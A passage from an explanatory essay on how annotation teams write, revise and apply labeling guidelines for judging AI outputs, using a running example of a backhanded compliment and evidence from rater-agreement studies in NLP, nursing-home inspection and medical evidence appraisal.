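Suppose the raters have finished 4,000 of their 10,000 outputs when Kofi reaches the card. The guideline doesn't mention praise. He can guess and move on, or post the card in the team's chat and ask whether a compliment can be demeaning. If the programme pays him by the item, he earns more by guessing.

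Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, recommend adding the label "I don't know" so that raters don't have to force a doubtful text into an unsuitable category. Raising a doubt then takes hardly more effort than hiding it. But the label helps only raters who have doubts, and neither Tom nor Ines has any about Dana's card.

Unless someone checks the cause, a team may blame raters for problems that come from an unclear guideline. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note in *Revolt* that writing comprehensive guidelines for crowdworkers is often prohibitive, even for seemingly simple concepts. They add that screening out poor workers doesn't fix an ambiguous guideline and can lead a team to reject honest work.

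A team can also search for gaps that no rater has reported. *RubricCraft* (2026), which describes software for drafting scoring criteria, treats a rubric as incomplete if attempts at a task differ materially in a way that no criterion covers. A labeling team could apply the same test by comparing Dana's card with "Dana did excellent work on the bridge", which has the same label, and asking whether the difference between them should matter.

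Suppose Kofi does ask, and the manager rules that the card is demeaning. As with a gold item, raters need the reason along with the label, and they also need to know roughly which other cases the reason covers. A manager can easily misjudge this from a single example. *ValiAssist* (2026), a study of software that helps instructors check AI-written feedback on students' programs, reports that instructors couldn't tell whether a criterion would hold beyond the case that had prompted it, so they hesitated to apply it widely. The software therefore shows them which passages a criterion matches. Before announcing the ruling, the manager could similarly try it on fifty finished outputs that praise someone and look for absurd results.

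The announcement may not reach everyone. If two of the five raters miss the message and each output goes to one rater, about two fifths of later backhanded compliments will still be labeled the old way. Agreement may even fall after a good ruling, because raters who used to make the same mistake now disagree. Tom could mark the message "read" without understanding it, so his labels on two new backhanded compliments would be some evidence of whether he understood.

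Finally, someone has to turn the discussion into a guideline entry:

*Version 1.3, entry 14: Praise is demeaning if it depends on low expectations of a group. Demeaning: "Dana kept up with the engineers remarkably well for a mother of three." Not demeaning: "Dana did excellent work on the bridge."*

### Two versions in one dataset

The team still has 4,000 labels from before the ruling. Suppose 4% of all outputs are backhanded compliments, and raters called 25% of them demeaning before the ruling and 90% afterwards. Another 5% of outputs are demeaning in ways nobody disputes.

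| | First 4,000 outputs | Last 6,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backhanded compliments | 160 | 240 |
| Of these, labeled demeaning | 40 | 216 |
| Other outputs labeled demeaning | 200 | 300 |
| Share of all outputs labeled demeaning | 6.0% | 8.6% |

If the first 4,000 outputs came from an old chatbot and the rest from a replacement that behaved identically, the change in the guideline alone would lead a reader to conclude that the new chatbot was over 40% more demeaning.

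Relabeling all 4,000 outputs at a minute each would take about 67 hours. Rechecking only the outputs on which raters disagreed would be faster, but it would miss many of the affected ones. Suppose three raters had labeled each output, and each independently had a 25% chance of calling a backhanded compliment demeaning. All three would have called it harmless 42% of the time (0.75³), so the recheck would miss about 68 of the 160. Searching for outputs that combine praise with a mention of a group would find more of them. The team could then relabel a random sample of the rest to estimate how many remain.

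If the team can't do any of this, it can at least record which guideline version each label was made under, as it would for gold items. Boudoua and colleagues advise depositing the guidelines with the annotated data. If each label also has a version number, a later researcher could analyze the labels from before and after the revision separately.

### What laboratories and platforms have documented

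Some of the best-known descriptions of how raters got answers to their questions come from OpenAI's early work on human feedback. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers trained raters with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement with about 40 contractors.

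The researchers also disclosed that the instructions changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Readers can therefore take into account that the two sets of labels followed different priorities.

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote in *How Should AI Systems Behave, and Who Should Decide?* that it met its reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify its guidance. Raters in a shared chat could presumably read the answers to one another's questions, including ones they hadn't thought to ask. But OpenAI didn't say how many questions raters asked or how often an answer led to a change in the written instructions. These accounts are also too old to establish how OpenAI runs its programmes today.

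Thomson Reuters, which builds AI models for legal and other professional work, has published a more recent account. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) recommend a calibration round on difficult items, after which the team updates the guideline. If two experts deadlock, a neutral expert chosen in advance decides, so that the person who argues longest doesn't win by default. The team then uses the patterns of disagreement to revise the guideline and the criteria for an AI judge. Chen and colleagues say this workflow has been effective in practice, but they don't measure what each step contributes.

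*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes almost the opposite arrangement. The researchers wrote the questions and guidelines, but a separate team handled all contact with the 46 raters behind an information barrier. This prevents researchers from nudging raters towards answers that favor their own method. It probably makes clarification slower, since raters' questions go through people who didn't write the guidelines, although the paper doesn't discuss this.

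Raters can also propose changes. Park et al. (2024) tested DynamicLabels, a tool that collects crowdworkers' suggestions for revising a set of labels. In a study with 16 participants, the tool helped AI practitioners notice conflicts and edge cases they might otherwise have overlooked.

Meta publishes dated changes to its public content rules, so outsiders can compare the old and new wording. Its moderators also use more detailed internal guidance, so the public record doesn't show everything they apply. In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, criticized the company for hastily announcing major changes that January and departing from its regular procedure.

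### Rulings as precedents

Raters can use a ruling as a rule, by applying the sentence in entry 14 to new cases, or as a precedent, by comparing new cases with Dana's card. The legal scholar Edward Levi described the second kind of reasoning in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* in 1949. A judge notices that a new case resembles an old one, states the rule implicit in the old decision and applies it to the new case, and may restate the rule in the process.

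Suppose the next hard item is "Aiko finished the marathon in four hours, which is remarkable for a runner with one leg." The praise depends on an expectation that runners with one leg will be slower, so the item seems demeaning under entry 14. But the team called Dana's card demeaning because it presented mothers as less capable colleagues. The remark about Aiko need not assume anything about disabled people beyond the difficulty of running 42 kilometres on one leg. A rater who compares the item with Dana's card can therefore explain how the two cases differ.

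If the team had only the sentence in entry 14, Aiko's case would fall under it, and raters would have to add a written exception to decide otherwise. With a precedent, they can ask whether the reason for the old decision still applies. A recorded case also preserves details that seemed unimportant at the time. If the team later has to decide whether it matters that a chatbot rather than a colleague wrote the card, it can look back at the card, whereas entry 14 doesn't mention the writer.

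With this freedom, Tom and Ines may disagree about which resemblance counts, since any two texts resemble each other in some way. Tom could say that Aiko and Dana both overcame a disadvantage, so if one remark is harmless, the other must be too. Raters also can't compare a new item with 300 earlier rulings, so they will use the few they remember. The team can help by grouping rulings by the reason behind them and marking those it has overruled.

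The team also has to say how much authority a ruling has. The Oversight Board's charter treats earlier decisions as highly persuasive when the facts and policies are substantially similar. A labeling programme could adopt the same standard, or it could require raters to follow every ruling until a manager changes it. Raters will become consistent sooner if they must follow every ruling, but a bad early ruling will do more damage.

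### Why standards change as people see more items

A rater's standard can also change without a ruling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. People who label web pages or spam refine their idea of the category as they go, so they may label the same kind of item differently early and late in the work. Across five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, Kulesza and colleagues studied this problem and tested tools that let people group items while labeling. People who used the tools labeled more consistently than those who labeled the traditional way. Such groups would also help with relabeling, because if Kofi had kept the backhanded compliments together, the team could have found them all when the ruling came.

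Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed something similar when people judged the output of AI models. Nine professionals who worked with such models used a tool that asked them to grade outputs and define criteria for automatic checks. Most worked on lists of names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what those criteria were, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

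Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two began by failing any list containing anything other than a proper noun, then wanted to pass lists in which most entries were proper nouns. They may have realized that the original criterion was too strict, or lowered the standard to suit what the model could do. Participants in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and the paper raises the same doubt about how far such changes are genuine rather than reactions to the particular outputs people see.

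A change in how Tom applies "demeaning" is ambiguous in the same way. If he starts to notice low expectations that he used to miss after rating a hundred backhanded compliments, he has learned something about the items. But if he finds Dana's card too mild to label after a week of vicious slurs, his standard has drifted because of the other items in the queue.

### Detecting drift with repeated items

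Raters who become more lenient together may still agree perfectly. The team can detect this shift by putting old items back into the queue unannounced and comparing each rater's new labels with the old ones.

Raters normally change some answers when they label the same items again. In experiments on four language tasks, people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose Tom relabels 200 outputs from two months earlier and changes 30 of his answers. If his standard hasn't moved, changes are equally likely in either direction, so about 15 should go from "demeaning" to "not demeaning" and about 15 the other way. If 25 of the 30 go to "not demeaning", he has probably become more lenient, since chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 3,000 tries.

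If the team has issued a ruling in the meantime, it should separately analyze the items the ruling covers. Tom should change his labels on backhanded compliments after entry 14, but the ruling wouldn't explain it if he also became harsher towards jokes about accountants.

Repeated items show that a standard has moved, but the team still has to find out whether the change was an improvement. The team can show Tom his old and new labels without dates and ask which he prefers and why. If he prefers the new label and points to something he had overlooked, he has probably learned. If he prefers the old one or can't explain the change, the team should suspect drift. His preference isn't decisive, because he will judge by his current standard, so an outsider should also read his reasons.

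Raters can also hide a change in their standards. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. If Tom does this with items he remembers, his labels will look stable although his opinion has changed. Waiting longer before repeating an item and telling raters that they may revise earlier labels both reduce this problem.

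### How many guidelines have flaws?

In *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024), Ruan, Wang and Wan found at least one of eight recurring types of flaw in 175 of 227 guidelines (77%). All the guidelines were for judging computer-generated text, and they came from papers at three major language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2022.

The most common flaws were ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales. Others were unaddressed edge cases, unconscious bias, ethical oversights, assumptions about what raters already know, and needlessly rigid or complicated instructions, with an eighth category for everything else. Ruan and colleagues give a made-up example of a guideline that asks raters to rank summaries but doesn't explain what to do when two are equally good.

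Four college students identified the flaws. They received the same kind of training as other raters, passed a test on ten guidelines and had to redo a day's work if their accuracy fell below 80%. Two students labeled each guideline, and a third settled disagreements. They applied the categories fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.722.

The 77% is the share of guidelines that students judged flawed, not the share that produced bad labels. Ruan and colleagues didn't test whether raters disagreed more under the flawed guidelines. The figure also depends on how strictly the students judged, since every guideline leaves out some edge case and a determined reader could fault nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues write that these flaws recur regardless of domain, but the sample covers only one kind of task. The figure still suggests that authors often publish guidelines whose gaps a trained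 student can spot.

Ruan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an AI model from 2022, write guidelines for comparison. More than half had flaws. People were more likely to neglect edge cases, while the model was more likely to write rigid and complicated instructions. A team that adds a clause after every hard case may cover the edge cases but gradually make its guideline rigid and complicated.

### Does revision turn the practice into text?

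Only a few people know about a ruling at first, but anyone can read it once it is added to the guideline. A supporter of the text account could therefore say that discussion and correction are just how a team discovers what to write. After enough revisions, a newcomer could read in an afternoon what the first raters took months to work out.

*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisors, offers some support for this. Two raters labeled pilot conversations, and the team reviewed their disagreements and refined the guideline until agreement was stable. In the main work, the raters' kappas, again with partial credit for near misses, were 0.75 for logic and 0.71 for realism. Two newcomers who had not helped develop the guideline then labeled 30 conversations, with agreements of 0.9 and 0.78. They apparently did at least as well as the raters who had been through the discussions. But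 30 conversations is a small sample, and the figures seem to describe the newcomers' agreement with each other, so their labels may not have matched the original raters'. Nobody tested the first draft on other newcomers, so the study doesn't show how much the revisions helped.

But raters have to apply each new entry, just as they had to apply the three clauses that Tom and Ines disputed. Suppose the team records its decision about Aiko as entry 15: "Praise is not demeaning if it recognizes a real difficulty." This settles Aiko's case, but Tom reads the entry and reopens the case of Dana's card, the first in the series. He says that looking after three children is a real difficulty, so the card isn't demeaning after all.

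Raters who took part in the discussion can answer Tom. They remember that the team excused the remark about Aiko because running on one leg is physically harder, and that Ines asked whether anyone would write Dana's sentence about a father. A newcomer who has only entries 14 and 15 may well side with Tom. The team can add an entry explaining how the two entries fit together, and American nursing-home rules grew in much this way. Chen and colleagues recommend using an AI model to check a draft guideline for flaws, but they still consider calibration necessary because some disagreements appear only when raters apply the text.

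Even so, revision can put much of the practice into writing. Most backhanded compliments aren't like Aiko's marathon, and raters will be able to settle them using entry 14, without a meeting. A team could estimate how much of the practice the guideline has captured by counting the questions newcomers ask under successive versions. If those who start with version 1 ask 12 questions per thousand items and those who start with version 10 ask 2, the guideline probably covers most of the common difficulties. The team would also have to check the newcomers' labels, because people also ask fewer questions when they stop noticing problems or learn that nobody answers.

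## Does consistency come from the text or from the training?

Entry 14 began with Kofi's question and the manager's ruling. If the raters give backhanded compliments the same label a month later, the cause may be reading the entry, hearing the argument behind it, or a month of practice. To separate these causes, a researcher has to change the text and keep the training the same, or do the reverse. The calibration studies had no comparison groups, so their results can't separate the causes. A few other studies come closer, most of them from medicine, where raters also have to apply phrases like "high risk" from a written standard.

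### Sixty raters and three texts

The strongest evidence for the text account comes from a hate speech experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). Sixty raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with a short definition and the other with a detailed guideline.

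| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Follow your own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Two raters with the short definition disagreed about a post 27.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for two raters with the detailed guideline. The extra text removed more than three quarters of the disagreement. Differences in upbringing are unlikely to explain this, because raters were assigned a text at random. The guideline also didn't raise agreement by leading raters to give nearly every post the same label. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of answers with the short definition and 17% with the guideline.

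The short definition was no more useful than no definition. Raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who followed their feelings, and Röttger and colleagues infer that both groups tended to apply their own views. A one-sentence definition of "demeaning" might likewise leave Tom and Ines disagreeing as much as before, while several pages of guidance might help them agree.

However, no group received more training than another. Raters with the short definition might also have reached 0.78 after a good calibration meeting, and a meeting might have taken the guideline group even higher. Text and training also overlap. Röttger and colleagues recommend that guidelines contain explanations and examples, and a rater who works through those examples gets some of what gold items provide.

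Different patterns of disagreement can also produce the same average. With 20 raters, each post has 190 pairs of labels. An even split produces 100 disagreeing pairs, and a single dissenter produces 19. Agreement of 93.7% could therefore mean that the raters split evenly on about 24 posts and were unanimous on the rest, or that about 126 posts had one dissenter each. The guideline would have settled nearly everything in the second case, but in the first it would have left a core of disputes like the one over Dana's card unresolved.

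### The same label for different reasons

Two raters who choose the same label may still have relied on different parts of the guideline. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) used 12 criteria to classify sentences from news articles as subjective (five criteria) or objective (seven). One pair of raters labeled the sentences in the usual way. A second pair recorded which criteria fitted each sentence without seeing the two labels, and the researchers converted their choices into labels afterwards.

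The recording pair chose different criteria for 115 of the 200 sentences, but still gave the same label in 66 of those cases. The pair therefore agreed on the label for 151 sentences but on the criteria for only 85. Between the first hundred sentences and the second, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.46 to 0.58 for the labels and from 0.29 to 0.39 for the criteria.

Tom and Ines can agree on a label for different reasons without noticing, just as they could agree on the gold items that fitted both their boundaries. Both might call "He's very articulate for an immigrant" demeaning, Ines because it implies low expectations of immigrants and Tom because the writer had no reason to mention immigration. They would then disagree about "Our new accountant, an immigrant, starts on Monday," which only Tom would call demeaning.

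Some of the 66 cases may not involve a misunderstanding, because a sentence can meet two criteria at once and each rater may name the one they noticed first. In eight of the 66, one rater chose all the criteria the other chose, plus at least one more. The pair later discussed their disagreements about criteria. They settled 72 by adopting one rater's choice and 15 by combining both. In another 25, they replaced both original choices with a different one.

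The pair who labeled in the usual way said that as the study went on, they relied more on their own criteria and looked at the guideline mainly for difficult sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that these raters may still have been following the guideline from memory. The pair's agreement didn't fall, with an alpha of 0.54 in the first batch and 0.62 in the second. This resembles Fish's basketball player, who no longer needs the coach's instructions, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

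Recording criteria took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labeling. Ruggeri and colleagues considered asking raters for both the label and the criterion, but feared raters would choose the label first and then look for a criterion to match.

Nobody recorded which parts of the guideline the hate-speech raters used, so their kappa of 0.78 may include many matches of this kind. Such matches are real agreement and may be enough for a finished dataset, but they are a poor basis for predicting how the same raters will label a new kind of item.

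### A revised instrument and a meeting

A better text doesn't always make raters agree more. Comparisons of Australian and American nursing-home inspection involve both different rules and different inspectors. In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014) instead changed the wording for some inspectors in a single Dutch inspectorate and kept it for others. These inspectors visit nursing homes and judge matters such as pressure ulcers and staff professionalism on a scale from "no risk" to "very high risk".

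Their written instrument lists warning signs under each heading, and one sign is normally enough for "slight risk". The pressure ulcer heading has eight signs, and raters may add their own reasons, so "slight risk" can mean at least eight different things there. Four experienced inspectors suggested improvements. The revised instrument described good practice instead of failings, and it required raters to tick the relevant points before making a judgment, whereas ticking them had previously been optional.

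Tuijn and colleagues randomly assigned 25 inspectors to the old or revised version. Each judged 16 written cases online, eight under each heading. Fifteen inspectors completed the task with the old version and nine with the revised version.

Four weeks later, the researchers held a consensus meeting, which 15 of the 25 raters attended. Four cases under each heading hung on boards, and the raters had 30 minutes to rank each set by severity. They could move a case only if everyone agreed, and they had to give their reasons. Afterwards they judged 16 similar cases alone, using the old instrument.

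The study's reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from differences between the cases. For one rater judging one case, it is:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The variance between raters, $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$, is high if some raters are generally stricter than others. The error variance covers the remaining inconsistency, such as when two raters are equally strict overall but disagree about which home is worse.

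| | Old instrument | Revised instrument | Old instrument, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: reliability | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Staff: variance between raters | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Staff: average distance from the official standard | −0.26 | +0.77 | +0.85 |
| Ulcers: reliability | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ulcers: variance between raters | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Ulcers: average distance from the official standard | −0.06 | +0.43 | +0.37 |

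The revised instrument hardly changed reliability, but it changed the judgments. For staff, the average rating rose from 2.12 to 3.27, more than a full step towards "very high risk". This fits the text account, which predicts that labels will move as soon as raters read new wording. But the raters moved by different amounts, and the variance between them rose under both headings. Tuijn and colleagues suggest that it may have been naive to expect more agreement without training people to use the new version.

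The trial tested only one revision, and the consensus meeting suggests that it addressed the wrong problems. Some inspectors said they never gave "no risk" to anyone. Others avoided "very high risk" because they wanted to build up credit with the home. They also disagreed about whether to judge a home as they found it that day or as part of a longer development. A sentence could have settled each point, such as "Judge the home as you find it on the day of the visit" for the last one, but neither of the two changes in the revised instrument dealt with any of them. Uneven dropout also weakens the trial. Only nine people finished with the revised version, and Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that the dropout wasn't random.

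Reliability was higher after the meeting under both headings, but this time participation was not randomised. The 15 who came may have been the most interested, and nearly all the inspectors had already practised on 16 cases during the trial. For staff, the average judgment after the meeting was 3.81 on a four-point scale. Scores clustered near the top have little room to differ, which may explain part of the gain. This doesn't explain the larger gain for ulcers, where the average was only 2.99.

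The claim that the meeting improved validity is weaker. Former inspectors had set a standard for each case, and the raters' average judgments for staff went from 0.26 below the standard to 0.85 above it. Tuijn and colleagues still report better validity, because their validity coefficient rose from 0.34 to 0.48 for staff and from 0.35 to 0.45 for ulcers. But all the published validity coefficients can be reproduced with the formula used for reliability, which divides the variance between cases by the total variance. The variance between cases is the same in every condition, so the coefficients rose only because the raters varied less. The meeting seems to have made the raters more alike and considerably stricter, but the study offers little evidence that it made them more accurate.

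Adding a second rater would have raised reliability about as much. By Tuijn and colleagues' formula, averaging the separate judgments of two raters who use the old instrument without a meeting gives a reliability of 0.64 for staff and 0.53 for ulcers, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for one rater after the meeting.

### Why the average favors better instruments

Tuijn's earlier review, *Reducing interrater variability and improving health care* (2012), suggests the opposite. It covers 57 studies of attempts to make health professionals agree more. Improving the instrument raised agreement by 0.13 on average, training by 0.09, and both together by 0.10.

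If text and training contributed separately, improving the text and training the raters together should have raised agreement by about 0.22. The actual increase was smaller, which suggests that the studies in each group differed in other ways, such as task difficulty or how well the raters agreed at the start. A team whose raters already agree closely has little to gain from any method. So a gap of 0.04 between averages from different studies doesn't show that better instruments work better than training.

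The gain also depended on the kind of instrument. It was 0.52 for highly technical instruments, and Tuijn and colleagues give CT scanners as an example. If a fifth of the instrument studies involved such equipment, the rest would need an average gain of only about 0.03 to bring the overall figure to 0.13. A clearer definition of "professionalism" doesn't give an inspector new information about the staff the way a sharper scan gives a doctor new information about a patient, so the Dutch trial is the closer comparison for value-laden labels, despite its small size.

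The findings of the hate-speech experiment and the Dutch trial are compatible because the two studies tested different changes. Röttger and colleagues compared a detailed guideline with a short definition, while Tuijn and colleagues compared two versions of an already detailed instrument. Raters may gain a great deal from the first few pages of guidance and very little from rewording them. The raters' habits also differed. The professional inspectors in the Dutch trial had developed private rules about "no risk" and "very high risk" over years of experience, and a new form may not be enough to displace those rules.

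### A manual, a meeting and a workbook

In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain from a written document. Their raters scored the quality of 227 published clinical guidelines on rehabilitation. They used a standard instrument with 23 questions, each scored from 1 to 7. The questions covered six areas, including how rigorously the developers had worked and how clearly they presented their advice.

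Four raters prepared with the official manual and a tutorial, but their scores agreed poorly. They held a consensus meeting and scored again, but the scores still varied too much. The team then wrote a workbook that grouped the scale's seven points into three levels and gave examples for each question, and the raters scored a third time. The intraclass correlation measures how closely several raters' numerical scores match, where 1 means perfect agreement and values around 0 mean none.

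| Round | New since the previous round | Intraclass correlation across the six areas |
|---|---|---|
| First | Manual and tutorial | −0.09 to 0.66 |
| Second | Consensus meeting | 0.43 to 0.81 |
| Third | Workbook | 0.84 to 0.93 |

It is tempting to credit the meeting with the first rise and the workbook with the second. But everyone who used the workbook had already been through the meeting. Suppose, in round numbers, that agreement went from 0.3 to 0.6 after the meeting and to 0.9 after the workbook:

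| | No meeting | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Manual and workbook | Unknown | 0.9 |

If raters with the workbook and no meeting would also have reached 0.9, the meeting was unnecessary once the workbook existed. If they would have stayed at 0.3, the workbook helped only people who had taken part in the meeting. At 0.6, the workbook and the meeting would have contributed equally, and their order wouldn't matter. Mao and colleagues had no raters who used the workbook without the meeting, so their results fit all three possibilities.

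Practice could also explain part of either rise, since the raters were applying the same instrument for the second and third time. The workbook's three levels may also have helped by grouping neighbouring scores. The team already knew where the raters disagreed when it wrote the workbook, so the earlier rounds contributed to the text.

Mao and colleagues also gave the workbook to two older AI models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, which had played no part in the meetings. DeepSeek-R1's agreement with human experts rose from 0.613 to 0.709, and o1-mini's rose from 0.629 to 0.687. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.752, so the workbook closed roughly two thirds of the gap for DeepSeek-R1 and half for o1-mini. The workbook evidently contained information that a reader could use without having attended the meetings. The models gained less than the four raters did, but they started much higher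 than the raters had in their worst areas. AI models may also be poor stand-ins for newcomers.

### Guidance and training in one package

ROBINS-I is a tool for judging how much the design of a medical study may have distorted its results when the study did not assign patients to treatments at random. Raters consider seven kinds of bias, then give an overall rating from "low" to "critical" risk. In *Methodologically rigorous risk of bias tools for nonrandomized studies had low reliability*, Jeyaraman, Rabbani and colleagues (2020) had two pairs of raters apply it to 44 studies. Each rater worked alone, then each pair settled its differences. The researchers also tested ROB-NRSE, a related tool for studies of exposures such as pollution.

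In the GRADE Working Group's *Reliability of Risk of Bias Assessments of Non-randomized Studies Improves* (2021), the raters had 53 pages of public guidance and a median of five years' experience. Agreement on the overall ROBINS-I rating was still poor, both between individuals and between the pairs' consensus ratings. The initiation account predicts this disagreement between teams that share only a guideline. The result isn't strong support for that account, though, because the members of a pair had also disagreed with each other before they talked.

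For the second stage, the raters received a shorter document with simplified decision rules for this group of studies. The protocol, which Jeyaraman, Rabbani and colleagues (2020) published as *Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I*, also planned a training session by Skype in which the document's main writer went through it with everyone. Several weeks after the first stage, the raters judged the same studies again. Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues (2021), in *Customized guidance/training improved the psychometric properties*, used Gwet's AC1 to compare the two stages:

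| Agreement on the overall rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROBINS-I, individual raters | Poor | Fair |
| ROBINS-I, the pairs' final answers | Poor | Near perfect |
| ROB-NRSE, individual raters | Slight | Near perfect |
| ROB-NRSE, the pairs' final answers | Poor | Near perfect |

"Fair" means an AC1 between 0.21 and 0.40, and "near perfect" means at least 0.81. Individuals who used ROBINS-I still differed a good deal after training, but the pairs' answers almost always matched. This can happen when the remaining disagreements are mostly oversights. Suppose every rater misses a serious flaw 30% of the time, and a pair misses it only if both members do. Two individuals then give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and two pairs about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²).

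However, Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues report in *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability* that agreement between individuals using ROBINS-I fell from moderate to slight on whether a study had classified its treatments properly. A simplified rule can settle most questions and still create confusion about one of them. The time needed for each study fell from about 48 minutes to 36 with ROBINS-I, but rose slightly with the other tool.

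No group received only the new document or only the training session. The two would be hard to separate anyway, because the session consisted of explaining the document. The raters also rated the same 44 studies twice. The GRADE Working Group notes that each rater's scores before and after the training were only weakly related, and takes this as a sign that the training had an effect beyond simple learning. But the scores would also be weakly related if the raters had been partly guessing at first. Jeyaraman and colleagues call for research into which parts of the guidance and training work best.

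### The missing experiment

da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, assigned training at random, which is rare in this research. Four people who had never judged the risk of bias in trials received either minimal or intensive training in a tool for doing so. The intensively trained raters came closer to a set of reference ratings, and on the question about incomplete outcome data their kappa with the reference was 0.52 higher. With four raters, however, one unusually careful person could produce such a difference. The training also consisted of standardized instructions, so it may have worked largely as a better text.

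A researcher would need to vary text and training independently to separate their effects. Some raters would get a short definition of "demeaning" and others a full guideline. In each group, half would attend calibration meetings and receive corrections on gold items, while the other half would label the same practice items for just as long without feedback. All raters would then label new items alone. This design includes a full guideline without a meeting, a combination missing from the study by Mao and colleagues.

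Meetings also produce rules, so the raters who attend would receive extra text as well as extra training. To separate the two, the researcher could give a written summary of each meeting's decisions to another group that never meets. If the raters who attended still labeled new items more consistently, the discussion would have taught them something that the summary left out.

Some of the new items should fall under a clause of the guideline, some should resemble the practice items without falling under any clause, and some should be unlike anything the raters have seen, such as cartoons. The text, initiation and habit accounts lead to different predictions about the last two kinds. Asking raters for their reasons on a sample of items, as Ruggeri and colleagues did, would help show whether matching labels came from matching judgments.

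Researchers should also measure agreement between raters who attended different meetings, since raters from the same meeting might share an arbitrary convention like "take whichever comes first". Suppose kappa is 0.80 between raters from the same meeting and 0.50 between raters from different meetings with the same guideline. Much of the agreement would then be specific to each meeting, and a team that hired new raters and trained them the same way couldn't count on getting the same labels. A separate panel should also judge the items, since even agreement across all the meetings wouldn't show that the labels were right.

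Because people in a meeting influence one another, the researcher would have to count each group, rather than each rater, as one observation. Suppose kappa varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting that training raises kappa by 0.10, an experiment would need about 16 trained and 16 untrained groups, or 128 raters in groups of four. It would take about 500 raters to detect that training raises kappa by 0.10 more when raters have a short definition than when they have a full guideline. The second comparison matters more for a team that already has a good guideline and wants to know whether meetings are still worth the time.

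Few teams would have the resources to run this experiment for its own sake, but a large programme that trains new raters every month could run part of it with little extra work. It could randomly assign each month's group either to hold a calibration meeting or to receive only the written decisions from earlier meetings, then have both kinds of group label the same new items.

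## Do precise rules give more consistent judgments than broad standards?

Entries 14 and 15 conflict on Dana's card, and a guideline with 300 entries would contain many such pairs. The team could instead write a few broad sentences, such as "Mark text that treats people as counting for less", and leave the rest to its raters. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) argue that broad standards produced more consistent judgments than detailed rules in nursing-home inspection, contrary to what most people would expect.

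A rule specifies what to do in given circumstances, while a standard sets a goal and leaves open how to reach it. "Serve soup at 65 degrees or above" would be a rule, and "Residents enjoy their food" would be a standard.

### Thirty-one standards in Australia

From 1987, Australian inspectors judged nursing homes against 31 standards that governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another a "homelike environment". Inspectors had 20 pages of guidance on what to look for and rated each standard "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". At the time, Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought nobody could apply such vague wording consistently and were embarrassed to show the standards to American regulators.

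Their research group then tested it in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, filling quotas for size, ownership, state and type of inspection team. In each home, one experienced nurse rated all the standards alone while the official team of two or three inspectors did its work. The researchers barred the nurse and the team from discussing the standards during the visit. They also told the nurses to choose problem homes when in doubt, because these gave more chances to disagree. The chosen homes met 18 standards on average, compared with 23 for all homes.

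The team and the nurse compared ratings only after both had decided. They then discussed their differences and could change their ratings, both at that point and after hearing the home's reply. The reliability of the total score across all 31 standards was 0.93 before the discussion and 0.96 after it, and the home's reply made no further difference. On "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before the discussion and 94% after it.

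On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the ratings were "met", so these matches weren't the result of passing nearly everyone. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) also reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.89 for "homelike environment".

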